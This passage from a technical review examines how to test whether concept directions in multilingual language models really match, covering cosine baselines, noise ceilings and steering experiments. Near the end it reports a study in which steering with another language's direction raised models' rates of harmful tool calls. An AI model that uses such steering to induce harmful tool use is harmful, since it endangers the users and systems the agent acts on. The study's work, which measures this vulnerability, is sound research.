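A *t*-test of the 4 matched against the 12 mismatched values would treat them as independent, although each direction appears in four cells. Shuffling the pairings avoids this. The rows stay fixed while the columns are reordered, and the average of the new "matched" cells is computed for each order. Four concepts allow 24 orders, and the true order has the highest average here because each matched value is the highest in its row, so the *p*-value is 1/24, or 0.042. The lowest possible *p*-value would be 1/6 with three concepts and 1/720 with six. Resampling the words and refitting all the directions would also show how much the gap of 0.05 depends on the words chosen. With more than two languages, the evidence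 depends on the number of languages rather than the number of pairs.

It is better to average the absolute values of the mismatched cosines, because which end of a concept counts as positive is often arbitrary. If the researcher defines tense as present minus past instead of past minus present in both languages, the matched cosine stays at 0.95, but every mismatched cosine involving tense changes sign. Reversing both tense and formality would lower the mismatched average in the table to about −0.3, although the directions would be as close to parallel as before.

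The table also can't rule out an artefact that differs between concepts. If only the sentiment words have a frequency gap, that gap could raise the matched value for sentiment without raising the mismatched ones. The comparison concepts therefore need a similar gap, or the researcher has to remove it from every concept, including sentiment.

*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares individual Korean and English emotion words that match in meaning with words that don't. The matching words had a significantly higher mean cosine in every combination of six models and several layers, even after correction for multiple tests. Most reports of near-identical concept directions don't include a cosine for mismatched pairs. For example, Laurent and colleagues found an English–Javanese cosine of 0.983 in Gemma but gave no mismatched cosine to compare it with.

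### Emotional meaning in Polish, English and French

Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, tested whether directions agree more than chance predicts and whether they differ. They used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, rather than a transformer's residual stream. Other researchers had already rotated the Polish, English and French embeddings into a common space. Sikora and colleagues removed the component with the most variance to reduce anisotropy. They then used published ratings of 13,541 English, 3,584 Polish and 993 French words to estimate directions for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). There were no dominance ratings for French.

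The direction used for testing is close to a standardized difference of means. Each of its entries is the covariance between the corresponding coordinate and the ratings, divided by that coordinate's variance.

The alignment test compared each observed cosine with 1,000 cosines computed after shuffling the ratings among the words of each language and refitting both directions. None of the 1,000 reached the observed cosine for any pair of languages on any dimension of emotion (*p* < 0.001).

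The difference test pools the words of two languages, shuffles which language each word belongs to, fits one direction to each of the two groups, and takes the cosine between the directions. If the languages don't differ, the observed cosine should be similar to the cosines from shuffled groups, which should be close to 1. A much lower observed cosine indicates a difference. The paper shows the outcomes as plots instead of reporting *p*-values in the text. It also gives 95% intervals, obtained by resampling the words. The results table labels these as intervals for the difference between directions, but by the formula they are intervals for the cosine.

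| Pair | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| English–French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | |
| Polish–French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | |

Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is largely shared and that arousal and dominance differ more. The English–Polish results support this ordering. The lower values for French valence may be partly due to noise, since the French list is less than a tenth as long as the English one. The intervals don't correct for this because they are centred on the observed cosine, which noise has already lowered.

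The difference test handles noise better because the shuffled groups are as unequal in size as the real ones. But the lists contain different words, and Sikora and colleagues acknowledge that a significant difference could therefore result from the choice of words rather than the languages. Some of the differences they found clearly come from the training texts, since the words most associated with them included Polish towns and Québécois surnames.

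Like all unrestricted label shuffling, the alignment test doesn't control for confounds such as word frequency. If pleasant words are more frequent in all three languages, frequency could contribute to all of these cosines and *p*-values. Comparing English valence with Polish arousal would have given a baseline for mismatched concepts from the same data.

### How similar different emotions already are

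Comparison with unrelated concepts can show whether a similarity is specific at all, but closely related concepts are needed to test how finely cosine similarity can distinguish meanings. Recent work on emotions suggests that it can't distinguish them very finely. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, computed directions for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B from 1,200 English stories per emotion. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.987, "joyful" and "happy" 0.977, "compassionate" and "empathetic" 0.965, and "afraid" and "terrified" 0.933.

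A common offset can't explain these values, because Hollowell subtracted the average over all emotions and removed the main axes of variation in neutral dialogues. The values are high because the words are close in meaning. So a cosine of 0.95 between an English and a French direction for fear would be compatible with a French concept that differs from "afraid" as much as a neighbouring English word does.

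Hollowell also ran a label-shuffling test on the correlation between the main axes of the emotion space and human ratings of 45 emotions. None of the 5,000 shuffles reached the observed correlation, giving a *p*-value of about 0.0002. This does not show whether 0.987 is unusually high, because a shuffling test applies only to the statistic recomputed after each shuffle.

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares emotion-detection vectors extracted from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian examples. The cosines between languages were 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper cites them as support for a shared representation. The values varied little over five random seeds, so they are reproducible, but an artefact would be reproducible too. Vectors for a different task, such as topic classification,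 would show how much of the similarity is specific to emotion.

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much lower cosines and had a better baseline. They estimated directions for six emotions from stories and from images in three models that process both text and images. Matching text and image directions had an average cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31. Each set of six directions is centred on its own mean, so the 36 cosines between a text set and an image set should average roughly zero. The 30 mismatched cosines must then average about −0.03 to −0.06, which is lower than even the lowest matched average.

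Xing and colleagues tested the correspondence by fitting a rotation from text to image directions on five emotions and applying it to the sixth. They repeated this with 500 shuffled pairings of the emotions, refitting the rotation each time. Refitting matters because a flexible rotation can make even wrongly paired emotions look similar. For one collection of photographed faces and two sets of synthetic images, all 27 comparisons were more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. For a second collection of faces, only four of nine were. A real correspondence can therefore have a cosine of only 0.2, even though a cosine of 0.95 can arise without one.

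### Noise lowers the cosine

Sampling noise causes the opposite error, making shared directions look different. Suppose the estimated English direction is the true direction *a* plus noise *e*, the French one is *b* plus noise *f*, and the noise is unrelated to either direction. The noise adds to the lengths of the vectors but contributes nothing on average to their dot product, so

$$\cos(a+e,\,b+f)\approx\cos(a,b)\sqrt{R_a R_b},\qquad R_a=\frac{|a|^2}{|a|^2+|e|^2}$$

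The reliability *R* of an estimate is the share of its squared length that isn't noise. Even if the true directions are identical, the expected cosine between estimates *a* and *b* is only $\sqrt{R_aR_b}$, so the observed value should be judged against this ceiling instead of 1. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the same formula for correlations.

A researcher can estimate *R* with the split-half check described earlier, where *r* is the average cosine between the directions from the two halves. Each half has only half the examples, so its noise has twice the squared length. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

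$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Noise in the estimated directions can greatly lower the cosine between them when one language has little training data. Said and colleagues report split-half cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 for English, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.93. Their Yoruba cosines are 0.10 to 0.40, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.57. Even if the English and Yoruba sentiment directions were identical, their estimates would have a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.73.

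*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports cosines between valence directions of 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and 0.16 for English and French. It concludes that the languages share the direction only partly. The method uses only nine emotion stories per language, so noise alone might account for much of the gap between these cosines and 1. A split-half check would help test this.

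Dividing the observed cosine by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true cosine, but the estimate is unstable when reliability is low. Suppose the observed cosine is 0.35 and the English reliability is 0.9. If the split-half cosine in the other language is 0.11, the corrected value is 0.83. If it is 0.05, the corrected value is 1.20, which is impossible for a cosine. When reliability is this low, we can't tell from the data whether the directions agree, and the only real remedy is to collect more examples. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes an alternative that estimates the noise from the variation between repeated measurements, without splitting the data. For a difference of means, this amounts to computing the expected squared length of the noise from the variance within each set and subtracting it from the squared length of the direction.

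Reliability doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept, because a frequency gap or a large coordinate is present in both halves and makes them agree.

The halves also shouldn't share anything irrelevant, so *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* put different speakers in each half. The happiness directions from the two halves then had a cosine of 0.60 with each other, and happiness had a cosine of 0.59 with surprise. Yet a classifier correctly distinguished the two emotions in about three quarters of recordings from new speakers, so the model represents a difference that the two averages barely capture.

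Translated examples cause a similar problem between languages. If the English and Yoruba sets cover the same topics, their sampling errors are correlated, and the formula for the ceiling no longer holds. Comparing the English direction computed from one half of the topics with the Yoruba direction computed from the other half avoids this.

Noise lowers mismatched cosines as well as matched ones. With a ceiling of 0.5, a matched cosine of 0.95 and a mismatched cosine of 0.90 would become 0.475 and 0.45, shrinking the gap from 0.05 to 0.025. A smaller gap for Yoruba than for French would therefore show that Yoruba shares less with English only if the researcher had first divided each gap by its ceiling.

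## Whether similar directions have the same effect when used to steer

Even a cosine well above every null baseline doesn't show that two directions have the same effect when added to the model's activations. Researchers who trust only interventions want to test that effect directly. If English and French share a direction for positive sentiment, adding the English direction while the model writes French should make the text more positive, about as much as adding the French direction does. If it doesn't, the similarity between the two directions has little to do with how the model expresses sentiment.

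Testing directions by steering avoids the choice between ordinary, standardized and whitened cosines, because the model's later layers determine how much each coordinate counts. If the English and French sentiment directions are similar only because of a coordinate that tracks word frequency, steering with the English direction may make French text plainer, but there is no reason for it to make the text more positive.

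### How the test works

1. **Extract.** The researcher estimates a direction from English examples and another from French examples, at the same layer and token position, and keeps those examples apart from the test prompts.
2. **Match size.** Every direction is scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the same number β, often the typical length of an activation at that layer. Otherwise a longer direction could have a larger effect just because it is longer.
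3. **Add.** While the model processes neutral French prompts, each activation *h* becomes $h+\beta\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the scaled direction.
4. **Measure.** A judge who doesn't know which direction was in use scores the outputs for the concept. The researcher also checks that they are coherent and in French.

One can summarize the result as a transfer ratio. If *E* is the score of the French text under a given direction, then

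$$T=\frac{E(\text{English direction})-E(\text{random direction})}{E(\text{French direction})-E(\text{random direction})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 32% of the French outputs are positive with a random direction, 60% with the French direction and 54% with the English one. Then *T* is (54 − 32)/(60 − 32), or 0.79. In the simplest case, only the part of the English direction that lies along the French one has an effect, in proportion to its size. *T* then equals the cosine, so with a cosine of 0.9, 90% of the effect would transfer.

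A single comparison can't rule out every other explanation, so the test needs several controls.

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No steering | How often the concept appears anyway |
| Random direction of the same length | The effect of any disturbance of that size |
| English direction for another concept | Effects common to all directions extracted in the same way |
| French direction for the same concept | How far this model can be steered in French |
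| English direction with its large dimensions removed, or with only those | Whether the coordinates that produce the cosine also produce the effect |

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studied steering for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy, in four models and added two controls stricter than random directions. The controls were directions estimated after shuffling the labels and directions matched to the real ones for how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The real directions clearly outperformed both.

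The control with large dimensions is the most relevant to anisotropy. The earlier invented direction has 30 in one coordinate and a length of 10 in all the others together. A researcher would steer with the large coordinate alone and then with the rest alone, first at their original lengths and then at equal lengths. The original lengths show how much each part contributes to the full effect. Equal lengths are needed because the rest is a third as long and might look weak for that reason alone. If the rest makes French text more positive and the large coordinate does nothing, the cosine of 0.90 came from a coordinate that is irrelevant to sentiment.

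None of the cross-lingual studies below appears to have included this control. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) does something similar in one language, though it splits steering vectors by their effect on attention rather than by outlier dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one part of the vector produced 88% of the gain on the target benchmark but 21% of the damage to general usefulness. At matched length, the other part steered comparably well but did far more damage, so measuring only the target behaviour would have shown little difference between the two.

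### Figurative language in six languages

Figurative language is a hard case for transfer because idioms are usually specific to one language. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Each direction is the average activation on up to 500 figurative examples minus the average on an equal number of literal image captions in the same language. They scaled each direction to the typical length of an activation before adding it.

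The models then continued other literal captions, with no instructions about style. A separate model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech, and it agreed with a human annotator on 93.5% of 800 English and Chinese outputs. Across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech, steering with another language's direction raised the average rate of the intended figure from 12.1% to 20.4%. After correction for multiple tests, the rate rose significantly in 233 combinations and fell significantly in 6. The increase was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and only 1.0 for sarcasm.

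#### The shared part and the residual

Liu and colleagues also split each language's direction into a part it shares with the other languages and a remainder. For a target language *t*, they averaged the other languages' directions for the same figure of speech, then removed from *t*'s own direction whatever lay along that average:

$$\bar v=\mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_{g\neq t}\hat v_g\Big),\qquad r=\mathrm{norm}\big(\hat v_t-(\hat v_t\cdot\bar v)\,\bar v\big)$$

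Here "norm" means scaling to length 1, so the test applies the residual *r* at full strength even if it contains little of the original direction. The table shows the published rates (%), averaged over the six target languages.

| Model | No steering | Random | Own direction | Other languages, one at a time | Mean of other languages | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 8.3 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.1 | 11.5 |
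| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 22.1 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 13.4 | 14.8 | 10.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 19.0 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 21.8 |

Random directions had almost no effect, and directions from other languages beat them in all 24 combinations of model and target language. Averaged over the four models, the transfer ratio is about 0.92. The mean of the other languages matched or beat the language's own direction in 15 of the 24 combinations, although it contains no information from the target language. The residual did worse than the language's own direction in all 24.

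The success of the mean direction is good evidence that the languages share something that affects the output. But averaging several directions also reduces noise, so this success doesn't show that the language-specific part is useless. In Qwen3-8B, steering with the Italian metaphor direction raised the rate of metaphors in Italian by 55.8 points, compared with 48.0 for its language-specific residual and 27.8 for the mean of the other languages' directions. In English, the residual made metaphors rarer than they were without steering.

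#### Directions for the wrong figure of speech

A control with other concepts gave less favourable results. For English and Chinese, Liu and colleagues averaged the other languages' directions for the wrong figures of speech, such as idiom, irony and sarcasm when the target was metaphor, and steered with that average. The intended figure appeared in 16.1% of outputs without steering, 25.3% with directions for the right figure and 22.8% with directions for the wrong ones. The gain from the wrong figures was therefore nearly three quarters of the gain from the right one.

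The right category had an advantage of about 5 points over the wrong ones in the two Qwen models and almost none in Llama and Ministral. For Chinese metaphor, the wrong categories did better than the right one by 7 to 9 points in three of the four models. The categories are related, so some overlap is legitimate. But all these directions were computed by subtracting image captions, so any of them may push the text away from caption style and towards something more expressive. This is the earlier problem of measuring two concepts against the same neutral set, but here it affects the output.

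A small pilot study makes the caption explanation less likely for metaphor. Liu and colleagues had a model write 50 pairs of sentences per language, each matching a metaphorical sentence, such as "His words were daggers to her heart", with a literal one that means roughly the same. Neither sentence is a caption, so caption style can't explain the difference between them. In Qwen3-8B, the Chinese direction from these pairs raised the rate of metaphor in English from 30% to 83%, and the English direction raised it in Chinese from 49% to 83%. Testing whether the same directions also increase idiom or irony would show whether they are specific to metaphor.

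### Grammaticality in 17 languages

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, tested a property with a clearer right answer. The directions come from classifiers that distinguish correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement in the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B, in 17 languages. They are classifier weights rather than differences of means. Rahbar added one language's direction while the model read sentence pairs in another, and measured how much more probable the model found the correct sentence:

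$$m=\log P(\text{correct sentence})-\log P(\text{incorrect sentence})$$

The margin is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. A language's own direction raised the margin by 6.21 nats more than random directions of the same size did. Another language's direction raised it by 2.85 nats more than the random directions did, which is slightly less than half as much and multiplies the ratio by about 17. The other language's direction had a larger effect than the random directions in 223 of 272 ordered language pairs.

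In four languages, the classifier recognized correct agreement in its own language no better than chance (50%). Its accuracy was 37.5% in Hindi, 43.3% in Urdu, 49.3% in Turkish and 49.7% in Arabic. Yet the directions from all 17 languages, including these four, beat random directions on average when applied to the other languages.

It is strange that a direction can improve a property when the classifier it came from can't detect that property. Perhaps these classifiers learned something about grammar that doesn't show in their accuracy, but the random control may also be too weak. A classifier's weights are essentially a weighted sum of the activations in its training data, even if it has learned nothing useful, so they point in directions along which the activations vary. A random vector has no connection to the activations. Rahbar acknowledges that the random directions match the real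 ones only in size, and suggests training classifiers on shuffled labels as a stricter control.

#### Pairs of languages are not independent

If shared directions reflect shared grammar, transfer should be weaker between languages whose syntax differs more. Rahbar found this trend after subtracting the effect of random directions (r = −0.22). Treating the 272 language pairs as independent gave *p* = 0.0006. But each language appears in 32 of those pairs, so one unusual language can shift many of them.

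The correct test shuffles the names of the 17 languages, which moves all of a language's distances together. It gave *p* = 0.155, so the data don't establish a trend, but with only 17 languages they don't rule one out either. Without the random control, transfer showed no sign of weakening at greater distances (r = 0.08). Random directions tended to have larger effects in the more distant languages, though this trend isn't significant either (*p* = 0.081).

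The same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' 408 comparisons. Each has its own significance test over about 500 prompts, but they come from only six languages and four models, so the 233 significant gains are not independent confirmations.

### When random vectors help too

Random directions can have an effect when used to steer, though they had almost none in the figurative-language study. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked examples of mathematics problems in English, followed by a question in another language. They computed a vector for each language by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on its translation into that language. They added this vector to the English examples, aiming to make them more useful for the question. They also tried the vectors of other languages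 and random vectors, all at the same length. The table gives average accuracy over 12 languages.

| Vector added | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | |
| Most distant language's vector | 62.1% | 1.1 |
| Random vector | 62.4% | 1.4 |
| Nearest language's vector | 63.6% | 2.6 |
| The language's own vector | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Random vectors gave 1.4 of the 4.9 points. The most distant language's vector did slightly worse than a random one, so its small effect is not evidence that it transfers.

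Some of the gain from random vectors may be noise. The scores imply 84 test questions per language, or 1,008 in all, so the 1.4-point gain is about 14 answers. Every gain in the table is measured from the same baseline, so all of them would be too high if the model happened to do badly on these questions without steering. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds, a language's own vector still raised scores, by 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 7.8).

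Kirtane and Huang chose the nearest and most distant languages by cosine, so their results also link similarity to effect. The nearest language's vector did 1.5 points better than the most distant one's, as expected, but the difference was only 15 answers. These vectors represent languages, and concept directions might behave differently.

### How a cosine of 0.97 can hide a different effect

For two vectors of length 1, the length of the difference follows from the cosine:

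$$|a-b|=\sqrt{2-2\cos(a,b)}$$

Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.97 differ by a vector of length √0.06, or about 0.24. That difference can contain everything that affects a concept. Suppose the English direction is (0.97, 0.24), the French one is (1, 0), and only the second coordinate affects sentiment. The cosine is 0.97, but only the English direction changes the sentiment of the text. If the directions were (0.99, 0.12) and (0.99, −0.12), the cosine would again be about 0.97, but they would push sentiment opposite ways.

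The sentiment directions that Laurent and colleagues estimated in Gemma may be a real example, because the coordinates used for steering made up only a tiny part of the full vectors.

The relevant similarity is between the effects of the directions rather than the directions themselves. Let *J* be the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. Adding a small vector *v* then changes the outputs by about *Jv*, and the similarity of two effects is

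$$\frac{(Ja)\cdot(Jb)}{|Ja|\,|Jb|}=\frac{a^{\top}Mb}{\sqrt{a^{\top}Ma}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}Mb}},\qquad M=J^{\top}J$$

This is the same formula as for the rescaled cosines, except that the matrix *M* comes from the model's computation instead of the variance of its activations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare features from different sparse autoencoders and shows that even perpendicular directions can have the same effect.

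The Jacobian provides an independent reason to prefer one rescaling over another, which standardization and whitening do not. It is a useful supplement to steering experiments but can't replace them, because it changes from one input to the next and its linear approximation holds only for small additions. Liu and colleagues added vectors as long as the activations themselves, so a similarity computed from the Jacobian might not have predicted their results.

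For the same mathematical reason, steering can't identify a unique direction for a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if *J* maps a vector to zero, adding that vector to any steering direction doesn't change the output, to a first approximation. So even if English and French directions have similar effects on the output, the model may represent sentiment differently in the two languages in ways this output doesn't show.

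Their most striking experimental example is less convincing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared a difference of means for sentiment with the main axis of variation in the same activations. The two directions had a cosine of −0.54, yet steering with them produced outputs that differed in sentiment by only 0.19 standard deviations, just below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. The outputs would also be similar if neither direction had much effect. The sign of a main axis is arbitrary, so the cosine could equally have been +0.54.

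### Transfer can work in one direction only

The cosine between the Bengali and German directions is the same in either order, but their steering effects depend on which language is the source and which is the target. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised the rate of the intended figure in other languages by 18.9 points on average, while directions from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6 points. German directions raised the rate in other languages by 6.7 points, and directions from other languages raised it in German by 19.4 points.

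Part of the explanation is that Qwen3-8B is weak in Bengali. When Liu and colleagues asked it directly for a figure of speech, it produced one in 20.8% of Bengali outputs, compared with 65.7% in German. Ministral did so in 61.1% of Bengali outputs, and steering it in Bengali with directions from other languages had clearly positive effects.

A simple model separates these influences. Suppose the effect of language *s*'s direction in language *t* is

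$$E_{s\to t}=q_s\,c_{st}\,\rho_t$$

where $q_s$ is the quality of the source direction, $\rho_t$ is how readily the model responds in the target language, and $c_{st}$ is how similar the two directions are in what they do. Dividing by the effect of *t*'s own direction, $q_t\rho_t$, removes the responsiveness. The transfer ratio is then $c_{st}q_s/q_t$, which still depends on whether one language had better examples. Multiplying the ratios for the two directions of transfer removes that as well:

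$$T_{s\to t}\times T_{t\to s}=c_{st}^2$$

If the English direction has 1.2 times the effect of the French one in French, and the French direction has 0.3 times the effect of the English one in English, $c_{st}$ is √0.36, or 0.6. This number is fairer to compare with a cosine than either ratio alone. It is useless when a language's own direction has almost no effect, as in Bengali with Qwen3-8B, because the denominator of one ratio is then close to zero.

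The model also assumes that the two effects have the same sign, which isn't always true of different concepts. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the outputs on 67. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects on each other, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity can't predict both effects. This problem is probably less common between two languages' directions for the same concept than between directions for different behaviours.

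The choice of layer can also create an asymmetry. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) finds that switching Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Spanish works best at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, while switching from Spanish to English works best at layers 12 to 17. A researcher who tested both at layer 6 might conclude that only the switch to Spanish works.

### How well the cosine predicts an effect

Ong and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five variants at most 23%. Whitening predicted best in the two Gemma models and the ordinary cosine in Qwen2.5-7B, so researchers couldn't have known in advance which to use. Raj found that the cosine between two behaviours' directions predicts their effects on each other significantly but modestly. Neither study compares languages, and directions for different behaviours are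 mostly less similar than the cross-lingual directions discussed here.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) estimated directions associated with harmful tool calls in five languages and applied each in the other four. Within each model, directions with higher cosine similarity tended to transfer better. Portuguese and Spanish had the most similar directions (0.83 to 0.95) and the strongest transfer, while English and Hindi had the least similar ones (0.41 to 0.82) and the weakest.

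The relationship did not hold across models. Ministral-3-8B had the most similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.90, but the smallest effects. Steering with another language's direction raised its rate of harmful calls by about 6 points, compared with 64 in Qwen3.5-9B. However, the procedure for choosing the steering strength also gave Ministral the lowest value (1, compared with 4 for Llama and 8 for Qwen), so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of cosine similarity from that of steering strength.

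Comparing a cosine with the size of an effect is also a mistake, because a cosine between languages should predict what fraction of a direction's own-language effect carries over, not how large that effect is. Ministral's small effect carried over almost fully, as a cosine of 0.90 would suggest, while Llama-3.1-8B kept 57% of its effect.

### Misleading successes and failures

Steering can succeed through a side effect. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in all the effects, and it was mostly the model becoming more elaborate or more terse. A longer continuation has more chances to contain a metaphor, so a direction that only lengthened the output could raise the rate of metaphors in every language. Comparing outputs of equal length would reveal this, and so would testing a direction for another concept. Random directions wouldn't,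 because they changed Ong and colleagues' scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale.

Steering also makes text less coherent. When Liu and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with directions from other languages, the share of outputs their judge found largely incoherent rose from 1.5% to 20.9%. Counting only reasonably coherent outputs reduced the average gain from 11.4 points to 9.4, so a study that didn't check coherence would have overstated the effect.

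Failures are harder to interpret, because steering can fail even when the languages share the direction. The model may switch to another language, as Llama often did when Laurent and colleagues steered it on Javanese prompts. When *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered formality in nine languages, about 90% of outputs stayed in the target language, and most of the others switched to English. A judge that ignores the language of the output may also count such a switch as a success.

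The steering layer or strength may also be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' tests with English metaphor in Qwen3-8B, the rate without steering was 35%. Steering raised it to 65% at layer 14 and 40.5% at layer 17, but lowered it to 16.9% at layer 20. Doubling the strength at layer 14 lowered the rate from 65% to 45.5% and made 70% of the scored outputs largely incoherent. Braun suggests that the strength needed may also vary between examples.

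Anisotropy makes it harder to choose a steering strength. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) warns that steering may push anisotropic activations into a region where they don't normally occur. Suppose an activation has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate and a length of 50 across all the others. A steering vector as long as the whole activation would about double the large coordinate if it pointed in that direction, but if it lay in the other coordinates, it would be about 20 times their usual length. Steering vectors of equal length can therefore disturb the model to very different degrees, even when one is a concept direction and the other is its random control.

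Testing each direction at several strengths, and comparing directions at strengths that degrade unrelated text equally, avoids much of this problem. The target language's own direction serves as a control. If the French direction makes French text more positive at some strength and the English direction doesn't at any, the two probably don't share the component that affects sentiment, however high their cosine. If neither works, the experiment can't show whether they share it.
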